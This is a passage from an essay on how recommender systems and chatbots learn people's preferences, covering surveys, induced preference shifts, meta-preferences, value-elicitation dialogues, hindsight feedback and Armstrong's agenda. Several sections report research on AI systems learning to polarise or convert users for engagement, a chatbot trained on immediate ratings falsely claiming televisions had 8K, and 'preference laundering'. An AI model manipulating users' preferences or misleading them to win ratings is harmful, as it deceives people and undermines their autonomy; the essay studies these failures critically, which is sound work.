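The "ideal" results are more open to this doubt. Finance tips sound more respectable than a paternity scandal, so a wish to look good could lead people to say they would ideally read the tips, which gets the tips recommended, and then to say the tips made them better off. It is less obvious why that wish would make people willing to pay more, but nobody in the experiment had to pay.

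Companies add a further bias if they keep only the questions that help retention, because they will drop any that lead people like Ruth to put their phones down. This bias matters less if people mostly return to services they are glad they used. The people who received ideal recommendations said they were more likely to use the service again, even though fewer of them chose to read the article. Retention may therefore be a better guide than clicks to what many users endorse, though perhaps not for Ruth.

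In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that recommender systems have no coherent normative foundation. The usual justification is that they estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying them. A company that replaces clicks with survey answers changes its source of preferences but still relies on this justification. It would need a reason to think that showing Ruth the gossip she says she likes is good for her.

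The best defence of surveys is that they only have to improve on clicks. The Twitter researchers propose using stated preferences alongside engagement data. They cite another Twitter experiment in which moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce how much people liked and shared.

Whether a survey adds anything depends on what kind of mistakes it makes. Suppose Ruth endorses half the clips she sees. Her clicks show correctly whether she endorses a clip 60% of the time, and her survey answers do so 70% of the time. If the two go wrong independently and both favour a clip, the chance that she endorses it is

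(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 78%

which is better than either alone. But if the survey asks whether the clip matches her interests, she clicks and says yes for the same reason, which is that she enjoys gossip. The second "yes" then adds very little, however many surveys she fills in. A question about what she would ideally watch is more useful even if it is no more accurate, because snobbery or embarrassment might distort her answer to it, and those don't affect her clicks in the same way.

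Suppose Ruth clicks on a clip that she says she would rather not watch. If the errors in her clicks and her answers are independent, the chance that she endorses the clip is 39%. The app should lean towards her answer, but it would be wrong about two times in five. It would learn more by asking her why she clicked.

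## Which changes to a person's preferences may a learning system cause?

Surveys, buttons and text boxes record what people want at one time, but an app can also change what they want. Ruth's app has shown her gossip every night for years, and it may have created part of her taste for it. Some changes of this kind are welcome, as when a music app leads someone to a composer they come to love, so a rule against all of them would forbid too much. But a rule that allowed all of them would let a system replace people's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

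### Why a system can gain by changing people

Some preferences lead to more engagement with a recommender than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons: the app may have more content for some tastes, and people with a strong taste for one kind of content may engage more than people with neutral tastes. Predictable preferences also increase engagement, because the app makes fewer bad guesses.

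A learning system can change people's preferences without any engineer intending it. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over months will repeat whatever sequences of posts bring the most clicks, including sequences that work by changing the user. Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated such a system in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the simulated recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones catering to their new views would succeed more consistently. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how often real recommenders do this.

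*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system can score higher by changing a person's preferences. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos. He rates seeing one at −100 and being left alone at 10. But a single video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further video at 100. Suppose a system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, it gets 20 by leaving him alone and 0 by showing him the videos. Over three steps, it gets 30 by leaving him alone and 100 by showing him the videos, so converting him gives the higher total.

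A system that plans only one or two steps ahead would leave Bob's preferences alone. But planning so few steps ahead makes it more likely to use other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets clicks at once but later makes users trust the app less.

### Three ways to remove the gain

For example, Omar might skip jazz whenever his music app plays it but wish he liked it. The app could change his taste by playing well-chosen tracks for a couple of months.

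In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a recommender's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. Here one such path runs through the user's opinions. To remove it, they would reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing those opinions then does not increase the reward. The model must leave out the effect of earlier posts, so they suggest training it on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

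The original Omar skips jazz, so his app would earn nothing by playing it and would probably never teach him to like it.

The fix may also fail to stop unwanted influence. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper on the same approach, warns that removing an incentive to control one thing does little if something else can serve as a proxy for it. For example, an app with no incentive to change a user's opinions might still have an incentive to change whom the user follows, with much the same effect. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that the result depends on how the designers obtained the model of the user. On one plausible reading, the recommender would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

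*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's preferences are the main example. The system scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action, so the system can't raise its score by changing that part.

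Their example is a robot that has to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot would have to push them into a river. An ordinary robot would do so. Under the new objective, the robot evaluates the short way as if the person were still on the path even after being pushed, so the short way is worth nothing and the robot takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the robot takes the short way.

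Omar's app would behave like this robot. It wouldn't teach him to like jazz, but if a friend took him to concerts and he came to like it, the app would start playing it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who grow more interested in whatever they see. It slowed the drift in their tastes without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the system's incentive to change people's preferences, but the system can still change them as a side effect. It is therefore safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that they seldom change for the worse unless someone is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions, but a taste for 20-second videos may be less stable.

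### Penalising unfamiliar changes

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a new recommender will change people's preferences before anyone uses it. They train a neural network on records of what an app offered and what users chose. The network estimates each user's current preferences by finding those that make the next choice likely, which requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Developers can then run the new recommender on users simulated by the network and see how their preferences change.

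The next step is to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good ones. They name a few "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust, and penalise a recommender for moving people away from them. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change that would happen if the app recommended things at random, which they use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The training objective is then a sum of three terms with equal weight:

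value = engagement judged by present preferences + engagement judged by initial preferences + engagement judged by the preferences random recommendations would have produced

The test used only simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. Their preferences started near 130°. In two other regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement moved users' preferences away from the starting point and concentrated them in one place. With the penalty, their preferences stayed much closer to where they had started.

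| Engagement judged by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which few companies would accept. The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum, so the rise in that sum shows only that the penalty works as designed, not whether the users would have approved.

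These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the recommender trained only on the network's imitation of them, the penalty still raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice its true value. A company relying on such estimates would pick the better recommender but underestimate the harm done by the worse one. Carroll and colleagues also say they set up the simulation so that an unpenalised system would manipulate people, and real settings may not always reward manipulation.

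Suppose Omar's app has taught him to like jazz. A jazz track might now score 4 by his present taste, −3 by his initial taste and −2 by the taste he would have had with random recommendations, for a total of −1. A pop song he has always mildly liked scores 2 by all three measures, for a total of 6. The penalty therefore steers the app away from teaching him to like jazz. Carroll and colleagues accept that, because their method is cautious, it will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

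### Which changes are welcome?

Suppose that Mina also skips jazz, and is glad that she can't stand it. Her record is the same as Omar's, so all three methods treat them alike. Ashton and Franklin (2022) make this objection to all three in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. Some people like what a recommender does to their tastes, and only their meta-preferences distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one.

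Ashton and Franklin sort cases by whether a person likes something and whether they like having that attitude. The four labels are theirs:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this attitude | Righteous pleasure (Ruth's documentaries) | Righteous hatred (Mina and jazz) |
| Dislikes having this attitude | Guilty pleasure (Ruth's gossip) | Guilty hatred (Omar and jazz) |

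The table describes people's attitudes to their present tastes, but a recommender also needs information about what they want their tastes to become, which Ashton and Franklin call a *conative preference*. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine. A person's attitude to a taste can differ from their wish to keep or change it, since someone may be embarrassed by a guilty pleasure but not want to lose it. An app can go wrong by changing people's tastes against their wishes or by trapping them in a taste they want to leave. The three earlier methods guard mainly against the first mistake and could easily lead to the second with Omar.

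People also care how their preferences change, and Franklin and colleagues call these wishes *preference-change preferences*. Omar may be happy to learn about jazz from a guided playlist, but object if the app slips it in late at night when he is too tired to skip it. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act made a similar distinction by proposing to ban subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and harm them.

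Ashton and Franklin propose that before recommending something, the app should predict how the recommendation might change the user's preferences and ask for the user's consent. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. The app could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that a user loves 1970s musicals and the user disagrees, it could treat the viewing that led to this inference as an anomaly.

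Consent makes Omar's case easy. The app offers him a course of jazz that may change his taste, and he accepts. Mina declines the same offer.

Ashton and Franklin did not test their proposal by building a system or asking users, and it depends on predictions that so far exist mainly in simulations. A film board can list a film's violent scenes, but no single clip turned Ruth into a gossip fan, and each of a thousand clips may have changed her too little to ask for her consent. Consent seems more practical for a deliberate programme, like Omar's, than for the gradual changes caused by an ordinary feed.

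The earlier methods could work if Omar typed "more jazz" into a text box, but only because his request would tell the app what he wants to become, which is the information Ashton and Franklin say it lacks. Serving the preferences he would have if he were better informed wouldn't help. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that when people's values really change, the new ones need not be more informed or rational than the old. Omar wouldn't know better than Mina just because he had come to love jazz. They argue that avoiding bad changes requires an account of which changes are legitimate.

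Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the hardest difficulty, which is that a system required to respect meta-preferences could change those first. Ruth's app might show her a run of charming clips in which people say that guilt about gossip is only snobbery. If she stops minding her taste for gossip, the app can get her sincere consent to show her more. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a similar process in chatbots "preference laundering", where a system slowly turns its own objectives into its user's wishes and then serves those wishes.

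Ashton and Franklin say that nobody knows how easy it would be to change a person's meta-preferences. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. This stability gives some protection, but less against an app that people open every day for ten years.

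### Which version of a person should judge?

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues states the problem mathematically. In the usual model of a learning system, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed function. Their model adds the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The Bob who dislikes conspiracy videos and the Bob who loves them have different values of θ, so the same video can earn a different reward for each.

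Before such a system can do what is best for someone, its designers must say which θ does the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each:

| Who judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converting Bob pays after three steps |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays after one step |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
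| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays |
| One version that the designers choose as correct | The designers must justify their choice |
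| Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

Judging changes by a person's initial preferences can also harm people it doesn't hold back. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, so by his initial preferences his assistant should motivate him to become one. But once he is a poet he hates it, and the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still goes by those initial preferences.

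The last answer in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A system may influence a person only if every version of that person who could result would rate its behaviour at least as highly as inaction. Omar's app would fail this test if his present self simply rated each track, because he finds jazz dull.

Another of their examples suggests that no general formula can decide which changes are acceptable. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she is up and energetic, she is glad it did and wants it to nudge her next time too. Her ratings are numerically the same as Bob's. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let an app convert Bob, and a rule that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

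Meta-preferences might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Even on the sofa, Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, whereas Bob doesn't wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function could also rate a change from one reward function to another. Omar would then give jazz a low rating but give the change to liking it a high one. This extension would still not settle whether a system may nudge Diana if, when asked, she wants neither the nudge nor the change.

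### Judging a path by where it ends

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on that model. They divide a person's preferences into layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, and track the person's beliefs separately. The system should increase the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: the system may cause only limited conflict between the layers.
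- *Reflective endorsement*: at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with the path that led there.
- *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences must stay close to what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- *Epistemic integrity*: factual errors behind the person's preferences must not grow.
- *Empowerment*: when the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

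Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but a designer imposes them. Ruth's wish about gossip is a meta-preference in the ordinary sense, and the constraints might or might not protect it.

Reflective endorsement judges the whole path from the person's final state, θ_T:

dissatisfaction with the path, judged by θ_T ≤ a chosen limit

Used alone, this test would permit successful manipulation. If an app turns Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist, the final Bob won't object. Carroll and colleagues had already warned that maximising final approval gives a system free rein to influence people. Kanwal and Tran use final approval as a constraint rather than a goal, so the system gets no extra reward for winning Bob over, but it can still satisfy the constraint by changing him.

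They don't directly discuss a manipulation that succeeds in this way. The other constraints have to rule it out, and in Bob's case they probably would. His preferences move far from the baseline, which exceeds the limit on influence, and he comes to believe things that are false.

Ruth's case is harder. The clips that talk her out of her guilt might contain no factual errors. Her wish about gossip is also a small part of what she cares about, so losing it might move her overall preferences no further than learning to like jazz would move Omar's. If the limit measures only distance from the baseline, it can't allow his change and forbid hers. The requirement of inner coherence might even favour the manipulation, since Ruth's layers agree better once the wish is gone. The requirement to keep her options open offers more protection, because her preferences conflict, but it is the only constraint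 for which Kanwal and Tran give no formula.

Which changes are allowed depends heavily on the baseline. In education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. With a good music teacher as the baseline, Omar's app could teach him jazz freely. But someone has to know that Omar wants a teacher and Mina doesn't, and these are again meta-preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe their formulas as a sketch and have not tested them. They leave the baseline, the limits and the measures of distance open.

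An app could instead judge the path by what Ruth wished before it began to influence her. As a related precaution, Armstrong's agenda relies on one-step hypotheticals, which are single short questions that leave little room to influence the answer. But a wish can become outdated. If Ruth had talked to a friend about her guilt and decided for herself that it was snobbery, the app would keep trying to change a taste she no longer minded.

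## Can a conversation draw out what a person endorses?

Surveys work best when people already have an answer. If an app asks Ruth for the first time whether she is glad she enjoys gossip, she may have to work out an answer on the spot. Psychologists call this *preference construction*, and it is common when a question is unfamiliar. Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 paper on this is subtitled "Is there anything in there?"

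In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) conclude from this research that a system should help people think before it records what they want. But if people form a preference during a conversation, whoever leads the conversation can influence that preference.

### Turning a dialogue into a reward model

Blair and colleagues built a system that learns what one person means by a value, such as respect, and then judges a machine's behaviour accordingly. Their first study used a simulated farm with four orchards, each belonging to a different character. A blue character earned rewards for picking apples, and participants had to decide when it was behaving respectfully. The system works in five steps:

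1. It sorts recorded scenes into groups of similar ones and picks a typical scene from each group.
2. The participant says whether the blue character is respectful in each of these scenes, and why.
3. A language model, GPT-3.5, suggests which features the participant seems to be going by and which others they might consider. The participant says whether these matter. If this changes their mind, they go back to step 2.
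4. The model estimates how the participant would judge each scene in a second set, and asks about the one it is least sure of.
5. The whole conversation becomes a personal *reward model*, the part of a learning system that scores behaviour. GPT-3.5 reads the conversation and a new scene, and answers "respectful" or "disrespectful" on the participant's behalf.

Step 4 uses a simple measure:

uncertainty = 1 − |probability of "respectful" − probability of "disrespectful"|

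If the two probabilities for one scene are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9. If they are 0.95 and 0.05 for a second scene, it is 0.1, so the system would ask about the first scene.

Step 3 could bring out something about Ruth that a survey would miss. Suppose she says that three evenings of gossip were badly spent. The system might suggest that she minds the lost hours. She could answer that she doesn't, but that it bothers her to laugh at people whose marriages are falling apart. A friendly interview with the same celebrities would then be fine.

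Blair and colleagues tested the system on 21 people with the farm and on nine with a driverless car, which had to stay on course or swerve when either choice would hurt someone. After a dialogue of about a quarter of an hour, each participant labelled 50 scenes. The researchers used 20 of these to test how well each method predicted the person's labels. (The farm figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing would score 50%.)

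| Method | Farm | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations, without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, though the second was very small and its result only just reached statistical significance. The dialogue did best in the farm scenario, where people disagreed about what counted as respect. One participant considered only whether the blue character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Participants agreed more in the car scenario, where an ordinary neural network with 30 labels did much better than the dialogue, which used only six examples. A current language model would probably do better than GPT-3.5.

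The improvement is harder to interpret because participants labelled the test scenes after the dialogue, and Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect. If a suggestion gave someone a new opinion, it would also have changed how they labelled the test scenes. A model with access to the conversation would then predict those labels better, just as it would if the dialogue had brought out an opinion the person already held. Labels from a week before the dialogue and a month after it would help to distinguish the two cases.

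### From opinions to a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use conversations to collect and compare many people's values. They define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that aren't merely means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, but only the criterion they care about, that it is quiet enough to talk properly, counts as a value.

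Participants chose one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider when answering.

Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot can ask what good thing the rule protects, when the person last lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. These questions are meant to reveal what the person pays attention to when choosing. The chatbot then writes a *values card*, a short list of these things, which the person can correct. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide them towards their passions.

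The next step is to compare the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value *wiser* than another in a given situation if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it against something else that matters. For example, a parent might try to instil discipline because he wants his son to feel a sense of achievement. If he finds that encouraging the boy's curiosity works better, he may stop thinking about discipline.

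GPT-4 writes short stories about imaginary people who make changes like this. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each one became wiser. If most participants who judge a change say yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the situation it applies to. The cards and arrows make up the *moral graph*.

Klingefjord and colleagues find the best values for a situation using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose people judge value B wiser than value A, and value C wiser than B. If each judgment is an arrow pointing to the wiser value, B and C have one arrow each and would tie on a simple count. PageRank ranks C higher because it also passes some of B's support on to C. With the usual settings, A scores 0.18, B 0.34 and C 0.47.

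The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics, and typically took each person 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph, including people whose value others had judged less wise. On the abortion question, women with experience of the decision most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple vote count.

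An arrow in the graph is like Sen's ranking of rankings, because it compares ways of choosing. But participants were judging an imaginary person's change of values, and the aim was to decide how a chatbot should advise somebody else. Ruth could agree that a woman in a story became wiser when she lost interest in gossip, and still not want to change herself.

### What choices and survey answers leave out

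Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Full-Stack Alignment* why anyone would make this much effort. All three creators of the moral graph are among the paper's lead authors, so its praise for the method isn't independent, but the argument doesn't depend on the graph.

They point out that a preference is only an ordering, with no record of where it came from or what justifies it. Two people may both put their careers before their families, one from ambition and the other under pressure from relatives, and their lists of choices would look the same. The reasons matter most when circumstances change. Suppose Ruth ranks documentaries above gossip because gossip makes her unkind, and she doesn't want to be. An app that knows only the ranking might replace the gossip with a talent show whose judges humiliate the contestants, which would make her unkind in the same way.

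Edelman and colleagues make the same complaint about meta-preferences. Economists sometimes ignore choices influenced by addiction, or try to correct preferences for bias. To do this they have to decide what counts as addiction or bias, which they can't learn from any ranking of preferences. Adding preferences about preferences doesn't remove the need for such judgements. Even choosing what to ask requires some theory of value. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind is relevant.

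Edelman and colleagues argue that letting people write whatever they like isn't enough either. One public consultation about how an AI should behave produced the principle that it "should be fun", which gives a developer almost nothing to work with. They want *thick models of value*, structured descriptions that include people's reasons and how their values fit together. They admit that these models are still mostly theoretical.

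### Feedback after the consequences are known

Another way to get a more considered judgement is to wait until people know how things turned out. Companies train chatbots by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people say which of two replies is better and the chatbot learns to give replies they would prefer. People usually judge a reply as soon as they have read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that when the reply is advice, people are rating how well they expect it to work. The chatbot can get a higher rating by giving better advice or by making false promises.

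In *hindsight simulation*, a judge sees a likely outcome before giving a rating. A separate model produces the outcome without relying on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating doesn't raise the chatbot's rating.

The main test was a shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The chatbot can see the full specifications, but the customer has to ask. The researchers measured how well the customer did:

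- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the need
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid

If the cheapest suitable television costs £400 and the customer pays £500 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8.

Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, with a larger language model playing the customers. They then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the item they had bought met the need, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the item, and a return counted as regret.

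| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that people were just as happy with the chatbot that misled them, so satisfaction surveys can fail to detect misleading answers. In one example, the chatbot said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

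However, Liang and colleagues told participants what they needed, and their theory treats a person's preferences as fixed. Hindsight corrected a false belief about a television, but no one had to reconsider whether they wanted 8K. Ruth already knows what gossip is like. To simulate how she would feel the next morning, a system would need to know how she judges her own tastes, and that is what it is trying to learn. Hindsight ratings are also misleading when the outcome has changed the person giving them, as happens with Bob and the conspiracy videos.

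### Does the interviewer create the value?

A chatbot that asks Ruth about gossip for 15 minutes may record a value that she didn't have before the conversation. The best evidence on this comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026). The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas, and to fill in a version of the Schwartz values questionnaire for each. During the second dilemma, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

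Even so, people who talked with a chatbot moved towards values concerned with their own interests, such as success, and away from values concerned with other people. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to people who read the text, and all three chatbots had much the same effect. The shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

The fading is less reassuring for the method than for the participants, because an interviewer records a person's values at the end of the conversation, when an effect like this is likely to be strongest, and a system may then act on that record for years. The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had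 none.

A question's wording matters in an interview as it does in a survey. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed only the question they used to collect people's preferences, so that the answers would fit a particular mathematical model of preference. Machines that learned from these answers, using the matching model, behaved nearly optimally more often than machines that learned from answers to a neutral question. The researchers wanted this effect because it makes people's preferences easier for a machine to learn. In an interview about someone's values, the same effect could make their answers fit the interviewer's theory.

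In one conversation published by Klingefjord and colleagues, a participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds got a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage Muslims or Buddhists in what she considered false religions. The chatbot told her that the card would guide only its conversations with her, which seems to conflict with the project's aim of building a shared guide for a model that everyone uses. She refused again, the chatbot asked again, and she finally agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value.

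The researchers instructed the chatbot to keep asking questions until it could write a card with confidence, and 97% of participants ended up with one. Some of them may have had no settled value to find. Some participants saw a card that GPT-4 had written for an earlier participant and judged equivalent to their own, and 95% of them said it represented them well.

Such ratings are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, to do with an AI assistant. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about what they wanted. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answers and accepted more answers that broke a stated requirement. They missed more errors in the parts of the task that the questions had covered. For example, someone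 who said she wanted her lock professionally fitted might get a plan that includes this and not notice that the fitter is coming after her deadline. People who have just spent fifteen minutes answering thoughtful questions about their values may check a values card with as little care.

A blind test would be more convincing. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants rated replies written in the style of different imagined people before learning how the researchers had produced the replies. One imagined person was based on the participant's own chats with an AI, another on their answers to a values questionnaire, and a third was designed to be their opposite. Researchers could test values cards the same way, by mixing a person's own card with other people's cards and its opposite.

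Interviewing the same person twice would be better still. On Monday, one chatbot could suggest to Ruth that gossip makes her unkind, and a month later another could suggest that her guilt is snobbery. If she sincerely agreed with both, we would not have learned what she endorses from either interview. If she rejected the same suggestion both times, without a chance to prepare an answer, that would be fairly good evidence. Armstrong's short, one-step questions are another precaution against the interviewer shaping the answers.

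An interviewer can't be expected to have no influence on a person's answers. If people construct their preferences, their answers on a tick-box form are also influenced by its wording and by whatever they were doing a minute earlier. The advantage of a conversation is that the person being interviewed can object to a suggestion, provided the interviewer is willing to accept the objection.

### Are preferences the wrong foundation?

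*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the more basic objection that preferences are the wrong thing to align a machine with, however carefully anyone collects them. Two of its authors, Franklin and Ashton, had argued two years earlier that recommenders need to know people's meta-preferences. The two positions are compatible if a meta-preference is evidence, but not proof, of what someone cares about.

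According to the paper, people build their preferences in stages. They evaluate the options in several ways, weigh these evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. Ruth might find a clip funny and also cruel, and her preference depends on how she weighs the two that evening. Sometimes people have no way to weigh their evaluations, as when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship. They may then have no preference, and a system built to always infer one will infer a preference they don't have.

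The standard theory of rational choice covers how people can satisfy their preferences, but not which preferences are worth having. Appealing to preferences about preferences doesn't help much, since Ruth can ask whether her wish to be rid of gossip is a good one, just as she asked about the gossip. If she answers with another preference, she can ask the same question about that one. If she answers that gossip makes her unkind, she has given a reason, and the paper treats reasons and values of this kind as more fundamental than preferences.

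They propose that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant. It would admit when it was unsure what someone wanted, leave hard choices to that person, and sometimes put their values before their immediate request. It would also let those values change without manipulating the person. They argue that RLHF already works partly like this, because people who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge whether the replies are helpful or truthful, rather than saying what they would like for themselves.

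A defender of preferences can reply that the target should be what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, rather than every passing whim. The paper suggests how a machine might estimate such preferences. The machine could assume that people make mistakes because thinking takes time and effort, and give more weight to decisions they had thought about for longer. This might rule out the explanation in which Tom hates cake, though it is another normative assumption.

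The authors accept informed preferences only as a partial solution because a new value isn't necessarily better informed than the old one, as with Omar's taste for jazz.

The defender's second reply is harder to answer. The authors say that the people affected should negotiate and agree on what a good assistant is. Those people will bring their own views about which wishes an assistant should serve, including wishes about their own wishes. Agreed standards could stop Ruth's assistant from manipulating her or pretending to know what is best for her, but the assistant would still have to ask her whether she wants help to stop enjoying gossip.

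## How does Armstrong's agenda turn preferences and meta-preferences into one utility function?

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda sets out a procedure for deciding how much Ruth's wish to stop enjoying gossip should count against the enjoyment itself. Armstrong published version 0.9 in 2019, while he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The procedure produces a utility function for one person at one time, which a machine could then act on. It has six steps:

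1. Find the comparisons that the person makes in their own head, which Armstrong calls *partial preferences*.
2. Work out what in the world those comparisons are about.
3. Fill the gaps with the person's likely answers to short hypothetical questions.
4. Give each preference a weight for how strongly the person holds it.
5. Group similar preferences and extend them to new situations.
6. Let the person's meta-preferences adjust the weights, and combine everything into one function.

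Armstrong wanted an adequate result rather than an elegant one because he feared a neat theory would leave out things people care about. He gave the procedure a default for most choices so it would always reach an answer and critics could see exactly what they disagreed with.

### Preferences in the head

A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect and holds everything else fixed. Armstrong's post *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives everyday examples, such as thinking that one painting is better than another or disliking being punched. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes someone who would rather go to the cinema with a friend than alone. This person's mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and almost nothing else affects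 the comparison.

His first mathematical definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, turned out to be too narrow. It could compare only two situations at a time, so it couldn't express the thought that the more people smile, the better the world is. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* replaced it with an ordering. Write w(n, v) for a world in which n people are smiling and v describes everything else. Then

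w(n, v) is no better than w(m, v′) if and only if v = v′ and n ≤ m

This preference ranks three smiles above two and two above one, but only between worlds that are otherwise identical. Armstrong later revised this definition too, and expected the final one to depend on research into how people think.

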